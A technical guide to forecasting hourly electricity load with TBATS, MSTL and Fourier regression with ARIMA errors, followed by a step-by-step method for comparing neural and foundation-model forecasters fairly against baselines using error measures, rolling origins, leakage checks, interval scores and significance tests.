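The possible periods are 24 hours (daily), 168 hours (weekly) and 8,766 hours (yearly). Load nearly always needs the first two. In *Is there AutoSARIMAX in statsforecast?*, a thread on Nixtla's Slack channel, Valeriy had fitted a Python version of TBATS to a series with 96 observations a day and declared only the daily period. Mariana Menchero of Nixtla suggested adding the weekly period of 672 observations, which seemed to improve the results.

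A one-day forecast usually doesn't need the yearly period. If load falls by 300 megawatts in the three months after the winter peak, it changes by only about 3 megawatts a day, and the level of a TBATS model can follow that. A forecast six months ahead needs the yearly period.

TBATS, like Prophet, needs at least two full years of data to estimate a yearly pattern. *MSTL* (Bandara, Hyndman and Bergmeir, 2021) describes a decomposition method that ignores any seasonal period of half the series' length or more. The R function for TBATS doesn't check this, so it will fit a yearly cycle to three months of load data if the analyst asks for one. Three or more years are better, because with only two, one unusually mild January is half the evidence for that month.

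Without the yearly period, eight to twelve weeks of hourly data (1,344 to 2,016 observations) are a reasonable start. The number of complete cycles matters more than the number of observations. *11.1 Complex seasonality*, a chapter from the second edition of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, saves time by fitting TBATS to only the last 1,000 or so values of the bank call series. Those values span less than 1.2 weeks, so they contain almost no evidence of a repeating weekly pattern. The same number of hourly load values would span nearly six weeks.

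The periods should be in ascending order. The R function sorts them if they are stored with the series, but Razbash's code keeps the order typed in the `seasonal.periods` argument. To avoid duplicate waves, the code limits the harmonics of each later period. If 168 comes before 24, this limit leaves the daily pattern with one harmonic, a single smooth wave that cannot have both a morning and an evening peak. A label ending in <168,6>, <24,1> is a sign of this mistake.

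### Transformation, trend and ARMA errors

The analyst can rule out the transformation, trend, damping or ARMA errors instead of using the AIC to choose. This saves time and can prevent an implausible forecast.

The level of load may change too little over eight weeks for the Box-Cox transformation to matter. A trend fitted to eight weeks of spring data may only reflect the change of season, so a damped trend or no trend is safer for forecasts more than a few days ahead. The ARMA error model is worth keeping for a 24-hour forecast because it uses the latest errors.

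These choices greatly affect the running time. With periods of 24 and 168 and every option allowed, the code fits the seasonal model at least 11 times, or at least 17 times if the automatic ARIMA routine returns ARMA terms for all six combinations of transformation and trend. With every option off, six fits can be enough. PyPI's *BATS and TBATS time series forecasting*, the page for the Python package `tbats`, describes the transformation and the ARMA errors as the slowest parts and recommends running without them.

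### Missing, zero and negative values

If the series has gaps, the R function keeps only the longest unbroken stretch and gives a warning. For example, if one hour is missing after the first 14 months of a two-year series, the function fits those 14 months, discards the most recent ten, and forecasts from the level and seasonal patterns at the end of month 14. The fitted model still stores the full series, so the analyst should check that the forecast dates match the data used to fit the model.

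Daylight saving time creates such gaps. Load recorded in local time lacks one hour every spring, and if the analyst enters that hour as missing, no unbroken stretch can be longer than about a year, which is too short for a yearly pattern. Leaving the hour out puts the daily pattern an hour out of step until autumn. A simple remedy is to fill the spring hour with the average of its neighbours and average the two readings for the repeated hour in autumn.

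Other short gaps need filling before the fit, for example with the value from a week earlier. For a business that closes at night, the open intervals should instead be numbered consecutively, as OTexts does with the bank's five-minute intervals, so that closing time does not count as a gap.

*forecast (development version)*, the R package's changelog, dates this treatment of gaps to September 2013. Version 9.0.0, released in January 2026, lets the package's ordinary exponential smoothing function accept missing values, but the changelog lists no such change for TBATS.

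A single zero or negative value switches off the Box-Cox transformation, in this case without a warning. Load can be negative where rooftop solar panels sometimes produce more than the town uses. Menchero's remedy is to add the absolute value of the minimum, plus 1, to every value in the series. The analyst then subtracts this constant from the forecasts. If the zero is a meter fault, the analyst should replace it with a plausible value, because marking it as missing would cut the series in two.

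### Checking the fitted model

Suppose the function returns TBATS(0.42, {3,1}, 0.87, {<24,8>, <168,6>}). The analyst should first check that both periods, 24 and 168, appear. A label without periods means a non-seasonal model had the lowest AIC, which is implausible for hourly load. One possible cause is a numerical failure. The code assigns an infinite AIC to any fit that crashes, so the non-seasonal model can be selected because the seasonal ones failed.

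The printed seasonal smoothing parameters, Gamma-1 and Gamma-2, show how much each seasonal pattern can change. Suppose the model has no transformation and its hourly innovations have a standard deviation of 30 megawatts. With a Gamma-1 of 0.0001 and a Gamma-2 of zero, a year of innovations typically moves a harmonic by about √8,766 × 0.0001 × 30, or 0.3 megawatts, so the pattern is practically fixed. With a Gamma-1 of 0.01, the movement is about 28 megawatts.

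The function `tbats.components()` returns the level, the slope and each seasonal pattern as separate series. The analyst can plot them to check that the daily pattern peaks at sensible hours and the weekly one falls at weekends. The components are on the transformed scale. With a power of 0.5, a daily component of 3 adds 62 megawatts to a load of 400 megawatts and 92 to a load of 900.

### How the Python versions differ

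The Python package `tbats` is designed to match the R function as closely as possible and accepts fractional periods. Its maintainers run the tests against R separately from their release checks, so a new release may differ from R without their noticing. Version 1.2.0 came out in September 2026. The previous version, 1.1.3, came out in April 2023, according to piwheels' release list, *tbats*. If parallel fitting freezes, the PyPI page suggests using a single core.

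AutoTBATS, in Nixtla's StatsForecast library, also chooses among models by AIC. Nixtla's *Models*, the library's reference page, lists only whole-number periods for it. In the Slack thread, Menchero explained that fractional periods needed more thought about how to choose the Fourier terms. The restriction doesn't affect hourly load, because a year of 365.25 days is exactly 8,766 hours. With daily data, rounding 365.25 to 365 shifts the pattern by a quarter of a day each year, which rarely matters. The restriction matters most for weekly data, because rounding 52.18 to 52 causes the calendar drift that TBATS was designed to avoid.

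Version 1.7.4 of StatsForecast included fixes that Nixtla expected to improve the performance of TBATS. Results from older versions may therefore understate how well the method performs, so a report on a TBATS baseline should name the package and version.

### Fitting times

Two studies timed TBATS on hourly electricity data. Bandara and colleagues used 100 artificial versions of demand in the Australian state of Victoria, each about five months long. *LSTM-MSNet* (2019), a paper about a neural forecaster, used two years of data from each of 300 Australian households. Dividing the total times by the number of series gives these averages:

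| Method | Bandara and colleagues: 3,601 hours, periods 24 and 168 | *LSTM-MSNet*: 17,600 hours, periods 24, 168 and 8,766 |
|---|---|---|
| TBATS | 25 seconds | 7.7 minutes |
| Prophet | 9 seconds | 18 seconds |
| MSTL decomposition | 0.07 seconds | – |
| Fourier regression by least squares | – | 0.8 seconds |

The household series were about five times as long as the Victorian ones, and TBATS took 18 times as long on each. The extra seasonal period probably accounts for part of the difference, and the computers were also different. Prophet's time only doubled. TBATS needed 38 hours for all 300 household series, while the neural network needed three and a half hours to decompose and train on them in one typical configuration.

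Testing over many forecast dates multiplies these times. Refitting a model on two years of data every day for a year would take about 47 hours for a single series. The R function's `model` argument can avoid most of this work by applying an existing model to new data without re-estimating the parameters. Re-estimating once a month and updating on the other days cuts the estimation time to about an hour and a half.

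The R function uses two cores by default for series of more than 1,000 observations, but the speedup is limited because only parts of the search can run in parallel. With hundreds of series, it is usually more efficient to give each core a different series and turn off parallel processing inside the function.

### No holiday or temperature inputs

TBATS takes no outside variables. This is easy to overlook because the R function accepts them and then silently ignores them, as Hyndman warns in Hyndsight's *TBATS with regressors*. AutoTBATS also ignores them.

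The forecast is too high on a public holiday and often too low the day after. Suppose load on a holiday is 200 megawatts below normal in every hour. With α = 0.1 and no other adjustments, the level falls by 200 × (1 − 0.9²⁴), or 184 megawatts, by midnight, so the forecast for the next working day starts 184 megawatts too low. To keep the holiday from distorting the next day's forecast, the analyst can replace its load with that of a normal day before fitting. The forecast for the holiday itself needs a manual correction, such as subtracting the average shortfall on past holidays.

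When temperature affects the series, the errors usually run in the same direction during a heatwave or cold spell. The ARMA terms and the level adjust after a few hours, but they cannot predict tomorrow's change in the weather.

Hyndman gives a theoretical reason for the restriction in another Research tips blog post, *Exponential smoothing and regressors*. Exponential smoothing models with regression variables, including some that Hyndman had published, lack forecastability. This property corresponds to invertibility in ARIMA models, which roughly means that more distant observations count for less. Ahmad Farid Osman, a doctoral student at Monash, proposed a version that avoids the problem, but Hyndman found it messier and harder to interpret.

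Darts, another Python library, offers a workaround. It first regresses the load on variables such as temperature, then fits StatsForecast's TBATS to the residuals. This does not work if the series has missing values. It has two further drawbacks:

- Temperature and load both tend to rise in the afternoon. A regression without a daily pattern will attribute some of that rise to temperature even when people's routines caused it, so the forecast for an unusually cool afternoon will be too low. Adding calendar variables to the regression, which Darts can generate, reduces the problem.
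- Some residuals are always negative, so TBATS cannot apply its Box-Cox transformation. An analyst who needs one has to transform the load before the regression.

Puindi and Silva (2020), in *Dynamic structural models with covariates for short-term forecasting of time series*, built the variables into the model instead. Their version, TSCov, keeps the rotating harmonics of TBATS and adds a regression term to the forecast equation:

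z(t) = ℓ(t − 1) + φb(t − 1) + seasonal patterns + Σ wₖxₖ(t) + ε(t).

Here xₖ(t) is a variable such as temperature and wₖ is its constant effect. TSCov also has no smoothing parameters. It gives the level, slope and harmonics their own random shocks and uses a Kalman filter to divide each error among them, rather than splitting every error in fixed proportions. The filter makes larger corrections to components whose estimates are less certain, and smaller corrections when the observations are noisy. Puindi and Silva re-estimate the variances of the shocks and the noise after each observation, so the proportions can change over time.

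TSCov has no ARMA errors, so it may forecast the next few hours less well if the errors are still correlated after accounting for temperature. The standard R and Python functions do not include TSCov, so it is less practical as a baseline than the regression described below.

### Wide intervals and unstable harmonics

If TBATS intervals contain too many outcomes in a test on past data, the analyst can refit the model without a trend. If that does not help, the analyst can set the limits from past errors at the same horizon, as with Prophet. For a forecast 18 hours ahead, the limits of an 80% interval would be the forecast plus the 10th and 90th percentiles of past 18-hour errors. StatsForecast offers this kind of option for AutoARIMA but lists none for AutoTBATS.

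The formula gives a separate interval for each hour, but a utility may need one for tomorrow's peak or total load. Since 2022, the R package can also simulate future paths from a TBATS model. The analyst can simulate 1,000 versions of tomorrow and use the highest load in each to form an interval for the peak. The simulated peaks will still vary too much if the model's slope is too flexible.

Adding only a few weeks of data can change the number of harmonics TBATS selects, for example from eight daily harmonics to five. Small differences in AIC determine the choice, and the search chooses the number of daily harmonics while the weekly pattern still has only one. It also fixes all the harmonic counts before considering ARMA errors, so it may add harmonics to fit correlated errors that an ARMA term would have captured.

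If the two models give nearly the same forecasts, the change is harmless. Otherwise, the analyst can reuse one fitted model for several months with the `model` argument or average the forecasts from several training periods. The R function has no argument to set the number of harmonics directly.

### MSTL decomposition

MSTL extends STL, an older method that separates a series into a trend, one seasonal pattern and a remainder by smoothing. For hourly load, MSTL works as follows:

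1. Fill any gaps by interpolation and apply a Box-Cox transformation if the analyst has chosen one.
2. Estimate the daily pattern with STL and subtract it from the series.
3. Estimate the weekly pattern from what is left and subtract that too.
4. Add the daily pattern back, estimate it again now that the weekly pattern is gone, and do the same for the weekly pattern.
5. Take the trend from the last STL fit.

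Starting with the shortest period helps keep the weekly pattern from absorbing the daily one.

To forecast with MSTL, the analyst repeats the last cycle of each seasonal pattern and adds a forecast of the seasonally adjusted series, typically from exponential smoothing. The seasonal window sets how quickly a pattern may change. By default, MSTL smooths the load at each hour over 11 days for the daily pattern and over 15 weeks for the weekly one. A larger window makes the pattern more stable, and the "periodic" setting fixes it. Bandara and colleagues chose the defaults from simulations, whereas TBATS estimates the rate of change from each series.

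MSTL accepts outside variables such as temperature only through the model for the seasonally adjusted series, which has to be ARIMA in both R and StatsForecast. Since the decomposition comes first, the daily pattern already contains the usual effect of warm afternoons, and the regression can only add the effect of unusual temperatures.

Bandara and colleagues tested how well several methods recover known components. On the artificial Victorian series, MSTL had a root mean squared error of 149 for the daily pattern, compared with 349 for TBATS and 371 for Prophet. This test favours MSTL because they built the series from an MSTL decomposition of the real data. They also simulated hourly series with five harmonics in each seasonal pattern, a design closer to TBATS. On those series, TBATS recovered both seasonal patterns more accurately than MSTL in all six settings, though MSTL usually estimated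 the trend more accurately.

Prophet did badly in those simulations, probably because of its defaults. It models the weekly pattern with three pairs of sine and cosine waves, so it misses two of the five pairs in the simulated data. With patterns scaled to a variance of 1, this omission alone should produce an error of about √(2/5), or 0.63, and Prophet's errors ranged from 0.62 to 0.66.

None of these tests evaluated forecasts. MSTL uses data from before and after each hour to estimate the pattern, but at the end of the series, where a forecast starts, there are no later data.

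### Fourier regression with ARIMA errors

The other close alternative is dynamic harmonic regression, which regresses the series on Fourier terms and models the errors with ARIMA. Ordinary seasonal ARIMA is not practical here because, according to OTexts' *9.5 Dynamic harmonic regression*, its R functions allow seasonal periods up to 350 but usually run out of memory above about 200.

The regression accepts outside variables directly. For half-hourly demand in Victoria, the OTexts model uses ten daily, five weekly and three yearly pairs of sine and cosine waves, along with temperature and an indicator for working days. It includes both the temperature and the larger of the temperature and 18, which lets the slope change at 18°C. If their coefficients are −40 and 120, each additional degree lowers demand by 40 megawatt-hours when the temperature is below 18°C and raises it by 80 when it is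 above.

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos call this a crude model because its residuals still contain a lot of information. One reason may be that the working-day indicator shifts the forecast for every hour by the same amount, although a holiday probably affects the morning more than the night. Forecasting with the model also requires future temperatures, which raises the difficulties described for Prophet.

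The analyst can set the number of waves, up to half the period, or choose it by AIC, as Hyndman recommends in *Forecasting in R*. This avoids the unstable search of TBATS, but the regression is not always faster. *LSTM-MSNet* gives no result on the two-year household series for the version that searches automatically for ARIMA errors. It marks the missing result the same way it elsewhere marks methods that had not finished within six days. Fixing the ARIMA orders in advance would avoid most of that search.

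| | TBATS | MSTL with exponential smoothing | Fourier regression with ARIMA errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Adapts | Adapts | Adapts temporarily through the errors |
| Seasonal patterns | Change at an estimated rate | Change at a rate the analyst can set | Fixed |
| Holidays and temperature | No | Only with ARIMA in place of smoothing | Yes |
| Number of harmonics | Automatic | None needed | Set by the analyst or by AIC |

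The entry for the regression's level assumes no differencing, as in the OTexts examples.

When a forecast needs covariates, Hyndman tends to use the regression, though he names its fixed seasonality as the main disadvantage. The fitted TBATS model can show whether that matters for a particular town. If its seasonal smoothing parameters are close to zero, the seasonal pattern is barely changing, so the regression loses little accuracy by fixing it and can also use temperature. If the pattern is changing, the analyst can regularly refit the regression on only the last few months so that old patterns drop out, but that is too little data to estimate the yearly terms, which have to be removed.

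## Running a fair comparison with a neural method

Suppose a retailer trains a neural network to forecast total daily sales and tests it for a year against three baselines. The network's MAE is 90 units and Prophet's is 120. Anyone who reported only these two figures could claim a 25% improvement, but the other two baselines have lower errors than Prophet.

| Method | MAE | Network's error relative to this method |
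|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 120 | 25% lower |
| Seasonal naive | 95 | 5% lower |
| Neural network | 90 | – |
| TBATS | 88 | 2% higher |

Prophet's error is 25 units larger than that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last week's sales. Most of the network's 30-unit advantage over Prophet therefore comes from Prophet's poor fit to this series. The network improves on the seasonal naive forecast by only 5 units, while TBATS improves on it by 7.

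A fair test of a neural network on a seasonal series needs at least two baselines. The seasonal naive forecast shows whether the network has learned more than to repeat the last season. TBATS, or exponential smoothing after an MSTL decomposition, shows whether a standard method that adapts to recent data does as well. If the network also uses prices or temperature, the comparison needs a third baseline that can use them, such as a Fourier regression with ARIMA errors. Prophet is worth adding if the company already uses it, or if the horizon is long and holidays matter.

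With the baselines chosen, the comparison has seven steps:

1. Fix the decision that the forecast is for, the horizon and the error measure.
2. Choose the forecast dates.
3. Give every method the same information.
4. Refit all the methods on the same schedule.
5. Score the forecasts and their intervals.
6. Test whether the difference could be due to chance.
7. Count the cost.

The analyst should settle the first four before seeing any test results. Someone who tries several horizons and error measures afterwards will probably find a combination on which the network outperforms the baselines.

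### The decision and the horizon

The decision that a forecast supports determines the horizon to test. A utility that submits tomorrow's generation schedule at noon needs forecasts for the 24 hours from midnight, which are 13 to 36 hours after its last observation. A test of one-hour-ahead forecasts is poor evidence for that task, because the latest load predicts the next hour much better than it predicts tomorrow evening. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes a related mistake, in which a model for tomorrow uses summary figures for the whole of today, which are not available until midnight.

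The analyst should report errors at short and long horizons separately, because a single average over a year can hide that one method is better for the first week and another for the rest of the year.

### How the error measure can reverse a ranking

The worse method can have the lower MAPE when some actual values are close to zero. Suppose a shop sells 80, 100 and 120 units on three normal days and 2 units on the day of a storm. Method A is off by 5% on each normal day and by 3 units on the storm day. Method B is off by 20% on each normal day and by 1 unit on the storm day. A's MAE is 4.5 units and B's is 15.25, but A's MAPE is 41% and B's is 27.5%, because A's 3-unit error is 150% of the storm day's actual sales.

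MAPE also favours low forecasts. A forecast of zero every day has a MAPE of 100%, while the MAPE of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. Taylor and Letham prefer MAPE because it is easy to interpret, which is reasonable for a large daily count of Facebook events. The review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) considers it uninformative for electricity because the hours with prices near zero dominate the average. An alternative percentage is total absolute error divided by total sales, which is 6% for A and 20% for B.

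A plain average of MAE over many series has a different weakness, which is that the series with the largest values can determine the result. Suppose a retailer sells about 2,000 units a day of one product and 20 a day of each of nine others. In the table below, relative MAE is a method's MAE on a product divided by the seasonal naive forecast's MAE on the same product and test days.

| Method | MAE, large product | MAE, each small product | Average MAE | Average relative MAE |
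|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 1.16 |
| TBATS | 120 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 0.82 |
| Seasonal naive | 125 | 2.5 | 14.8 | 1.00 |

The network has the lowest average MAE but is worse than the seasonal naive forecast on nine of the ten products. Average MAE is still the right measure if the retailer cares about total error in units. If each product matters equally, relative MAE is better. Averaging the methods' ranks also weights the products equally, but it ignores the size of the errors, so a method that is slightly better on nine products and far worse on the tenth would come first.

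*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* recommends relative MAE over MASE, whose denominator comes from the training data. If TBATS trains on eight weeks and the network on three years, their MASE values may have different denominators and so not be comparable.

The best forecast can also depend on whether it is scored by squared or absolute error, since the mean minimises the first and the median the second. If a spare part sells nothing on six days out of ten and 10 units on each of the other four, the mean is 4 and the median is 0.

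| Forecast | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 every day | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 every day | 4.8 | 4.9 |

A retailer who chose a forecast by MAE would never stock the part. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) describes the same problem with daily rainfall at US gauges. About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast from the foundation model Chronos was zero on most days. The smallest version of Chronos had an identical MASE to each of three larger versions on at least 97% of the test windows. The paper recommends checking that a measure changes when the model does before quoting it.

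The same disagreement can make a comparison unfair. A network trained to minimise absolute error estimates the median, while Prophet, which fits by penalised least squares, estimates the mean. On skewed data, MAE then favours the network and RMSE favours Prophet. Hewamalage and colleagues have seen papers that train only the proposed method on absolute error and then compare all the methods by MAE. They also cite a 2021 study by Koutsandreas and colleagues that found training on one measure and scoring on another made no significant difference to accuracy. That is plausible for roughly symmetric data, where the mean and median nearly coincide, but not for the spare part. If a method produces a full distribution, the analyst can avoid the mismatch by scoring its median with MAE and its mean with RMSE.

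### Choosing the forecast dates

A test on one period, such as last December, mostly measures how well the methods handle December. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from several past dates:

1. Choose a first forecast date that leaves enough earlier data for training.
2. Give each method only the data available on that date and forecast the whole horizon.
3. Move the date forward by a fixed step, add the new observations and forecast again.
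4. Stop when the horizon reaches the end of the series, then average the errors at each horizon over all the dates.

The training data can grow with each step or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest values. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, uses the growing version because some of its series are short. A fixed length suits a method that would otherwise give too much weight to old patterns. Different methods can use different lengths if the analyst chooses them before the test.

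The test has to cover the conditions in which the company will use the forecasts. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends at least a month of test periods for hourly or more frequent data with a short horizon. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* recommends at least a year and criticises testing on four selected weeks, one per season, because some winter weeks are windy and sunny and others are not. The longer period is better for electricity load, since one month can't include both the heating and cooling seasons.

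Taylor and Letham use a faster form of rolling-origin evaluation, which they call simulated historical forecasts. They make one forecast every half horizon rather than one from every past date. Forecasts from two successive days have nearly identical errors, so the second adds computing time but little information. In their test on Facebook events, they forecast from nine dates, one per quarter, and measured errors up to 180 days ahead.

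The nine forecasts overlap and together cover only about 900 days, or five separate 180-day periods, with two or three Christmases. Adding forecast dates within those 900 days would not help much, because the errors would be even more strongly correlated. Getting much more evidence would require a longer history.

The amount of training data also changes from one forecast date to the next, which can help or hurt a method. Taylor and Letham's first forecast had only one year of data, and Prophet slightly overfitted the yearly pattern, so its error on that date is a poor guide to its accuracy with four years of data. By contrast, the historical mean of a growing series becomes a worse forecast as the history lengthens, because it includes more old, low values.

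Spacing the dates by half a horizon can also mean that each lead time is tested on only one weekday. With a 28-day horizon, the dates are 14 days apart and all fall on the same weekday. If that is a Monday, every one-day-ahead forecast is for a Tuesday. A 30-day horizon avoids this, because each date falls one weekday later than the last. For a utility that forecasts every day at noon, the simplest choice is to test every day at noon.

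### The same information for every method

If only the network receives temperature, the comparison measures the value of temperature along with the value of the network. To separate them, the analyst can run both kinds of method with and without it. The MAEs of load forecasts, in megawatts, might be:

| | Without temperature | With temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 82 (TBATS) | 65 (Fourier regression) |
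| Neural network | 80 | 60 |

The network with temperature data is 27% better than TBATS without it. When the network and its baseline have the same inputs, the network is 2% better without temperature and 8% better with it. Most of the gain comes from temperature, which the utility could add to a regression. Likewise, if the network has a holiday indicator, Prophet should be given the same list of holidays.

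Information from the test period can also reach a method through data preparation. For instance, training a network on the components of an MSTL decomposition of the full series indirectly exposes it to the test data. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it has the same effect. All such steps have to use only the data available on each forecast date.

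Tuning can also let a network benefit from the test data. Suppose a researcher tries 200 network configurations, all with a true MAE of 90, and chance shifts each test score by a standard deviation of 2 units. If these shifts were independent, the best of the 200 would score about 84.5 on average, well ahead of TBATS at 88. In practice, the effect is smaller because configurations tested on the same days make similar errors, but even a much smaller effect would erase the 2% lead of TBATS. The researcher should therefore tune the network, Prophet and the other baselines on the same earlier validation period, and use the test period only once.

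### Test data that a foundation model has already seen

A foundation model's training data may include the series that the analyst uses for testing. Prophet and TBATS cannot gain from such overlap, because they are fitted only to the data that the analyst supplies on each forecast date.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the use of 401 datasets by 22 published models. Only 6% of the datasets had not been used to train any of the models. Lag-Llama and Timer, for example, were trained on a public dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used to test Chronos and TimesFM. Overlaps are easy to miss because the same data can appear under different names. One well-known electricity load dataset is called "Electricity" in two public collections and "ECL" in a third.

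Leakage can also be indirect, when a model is trained on related series from the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz with public transport in Madrid, in which a model was tested on metro data but never trained on it. One version was trained on bus, road and train ridership up to the end of the metro test period. Its MAE was 248, about 43% lower than the 439 of a version whose training data stopped before the test period.

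Nearly all the training series in that experiment were closely related to the metro series, so 43% is probably near the upper end. Meyer and colleagues also trained a small network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500 during the 2020 crash. Extending the training data for the seven indices through the crash reduced the error by about 12% up to the start of May and made almost no difference afterwards.

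To look for direct leakage in Chronos, Yang and colleagues compared its loss on rain gauges in its training data with its loss over the same years on nearby gauges outside the training data. The gauges in the training data were slightly harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, they found that the largest advantage consistent with the data was 5 to 6% of the model's training loss. That percentage does not translate directly into MAE, and it applies to one family of models and one kind of data.

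A second experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why the effect was small. They added copies of rainfall records to the training data of several models and continued training. A version of Chronos with 46 million parameters forecast a record detectably better only after training on an exact copy about 20 times. They estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of the gauge records only about once. TimesFM needed about ten exposures, and its forecasts also improved when it had trained only on near-copies or blends of records. Moirai showed no effect even after 320 exposures.

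Even a few percent of advantage from leakage matters when the margin is narrow. In the retailer's example, the network beats the seasonal naive forecast by 5%, so a leakage advantage of that size could account for the entire lead.

Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on dates after the last observation in any of the models' training data. If a developer does not publish that date, the model's release date is a safe substitute. However, Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from 2024 onwards was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, so comparing a model's errors in the two periods would mostly measure the change in rainfall. Comparing methods on the same recent dates avoids this problem, because an easier period helps all of them.

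The drawback is a shorter test. A model released in June has only six months of clean test data by December, not the full year needed to test electricity forecasts. The analyst can either test an older version of the model or treat the first result as provisional and repeat the test later.

### Refitting on the same schedule

Every method should be able to use all the data up to each forecast date. A network can take the latest values as inputs without retraining, and TBATS can update without re-estimating its parameters, but Prophet needs a new fit. If an analyst fits Prophet once in January and gives the network fresh data every day, Prophet's forecast for December will be missing the last 11 months of data.

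*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* recommends refitting every model daily, which means 365 fits for a one-year test. That may take too much computation for a large network. A reasonable compromise is to retrain the network and re-estimate TBATS once a month, update both with new data daily, and refit Prophet daily. Networks start training from random weights, so the analyst should train several and report the average error and the spread. If the company would use only one network, the fair figure is the average of the networks' individual errors rather than the error of their combined forecast, because combining forecasts usually improves accuracy.

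### Scoring prediction intervals

Coverage alone is an incomplete score because a method can reach 80% coverage with intervals that are too wide on quiet days and too narrow on busy ones. A good score should also reward narrow intervals.

The pinball loss does this by scoring one quantile at a time. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that sales should stay below on 90% of days. For a quantile forecast q at level p and an actual value y, the loss is

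p × (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − p) × (q − y) if y is below q.

Suppose two methods both forecast median sales of 1,200 units for Friday. Method A gives an 80% interval of 1,050 to 1,350 and method B one of 900 to 1,500. The ends of each interval are the 10% and 90% quantiles. If the shop sells 1,300 units, A's losses are

- 0.1 × (1,300 − 1,050) = 25 for the 10% quantile,
- 0.5 × (1,300 − 1,200) = 50 for the median,
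- 0.1 × (1,350 − 1,300) = 5 for the 90% quantile.

A's average loss is 26.7. B's losses are 40, 50 and 20, which average 36.7. A scores better because its interval is narrower. If the shop sells 1,450 units instead, A's interval misses and its average loss rises to 85, compared with 61.7 for B.

The pinball loss can be proportional to a business cost. If the retailer loses €9 for each unit it is short and €1 for each unit left over, the best stock level is the 90% quantile, and the cost is ten times the pinball loss at that level. On a day with sales of 1,450, stocking A's 1,350 units would cost €900 and stocking B's 1,500 would cost €50.

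The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole forecast distribution. It is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1. If both methods forecast normal distributions with the intervals above, sales of 1,300 give a CRPS of about 59.5 for A and 71.5 for B. For a method that forecasts a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it has the same units as MAE. Papers on foundation models often report a weighted quantile loss, which Yang and colleagues describe as the pinball loss averaged over nine quantiles and divided by the total of the observed values. When this loss is pooled over many series, the largest series dominate it, as they do an average MAE.

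A neural network may beat Prophet on CRPS even if its point forecasts are no better, because Prophet's intervals are only approximate. Replacing them with intervals based on Prophet's past errors makes the test stricter.

### Testing whether the difference could be chance

The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the difference in average loss between two sets of forecasts is larger than chance would explain. For each day, the analyst subtracts the baseline's absolute error from the network's. The test statistic is the mean of these differences divided by its standard error. If there is no true difference, the statistic falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

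Suppose the retailer tested one-day-ahead forecasts on 365 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 50 units for every baseline. If the differences are independent, the standard error of their mean is 50/√365, or about 2.6 units.

| Baseline | Mean difference (network minus baseline) | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet | −30 | −11.5 |
| Seasonal naive | −5 | −1.9 |
| TBATS | 2 | 0.8 |

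Only the difference from Prophet is clearly larger than chance would explain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from TBATS runs from about −3 to 7 units, so a year of data is not enough to tell whether the neural method or TBATS is better.

Forecasts several steps ahead overlap, so their errors are correlated and contain less information than the same number of independent errors. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) gives the test statistic for forecasts h steps ahead:

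DM = d̄ / √{[γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)]/n}.

Here d̄ is the mean difference, n the number of forecasts, γ₀ the variance of the differences and γₖ the covariance between differences k periods apart. If the retailer forecasts two days ahead and γ₁ is half of γ₀, the standard error rises from 2.6 to 3.7. A 5-unit lead over the seasonal naive forecast then gives a statistic of only −1.4.

For small samples, the same paper multiplies the statistic by √{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n]/n} and compares it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Taylor and Letham's nine forecasts each overlap with the next, so one could treat their average losses as nine observations with h = 2. A difference would then need to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level.

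A non-significant result does not show that two methods are equally accurate. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) finds that the test of equal accuracy loses power when the loss differences are strongly correlated over time, which is common when one of the methods is a naive forecast. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two groups of neural networks with the naive forecast of the S&P 500 over 966 trading days. Both groups had slightly higher errors than the naive forecast, but the differences were not significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15), and the paper concludes that the test period was too short to show a meaningful difference.

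The test also works for prediction intervals. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes a version that replaces the absolute error with a score for the whole distribution, such as the CRPS.

Testing many series separately produces false positives. If two methods are equally accurate on 1,000 products, about 50 tests at the 5% level will show a significant difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% here. It limits the chance of even one false positive but misses many real differences. The problem also arises with a single load series if the analyst tests each hour separately. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* describes hourly testing and an alternative that combines each day's 24 errors into one loss and runs a single test.

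Hewamalage and colleagues describe the Friedman test for comparing several methods over many series. It ranks the methods on each series and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, a follow-up test such as Nemenyi's shows which methods differ. With thousands of series, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the size of the difference matters more than whether it is significant. Series from the same company are also related, since one heatwave can affect hundreds of products, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence that the methods differ.

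### Counting the cost

The last step is to compare the value of the better forecast with what it costs to produce. If each unit of error costs the retailer €0.20 in waste and lost sales, the network's 5-unit improvement over the seasonal naive forecast is worth €1 a day, or €365 a year. That would not pay for many hours of an engineer's time. The same improvement on each of 1,000 products would be worth €365,000 a year.

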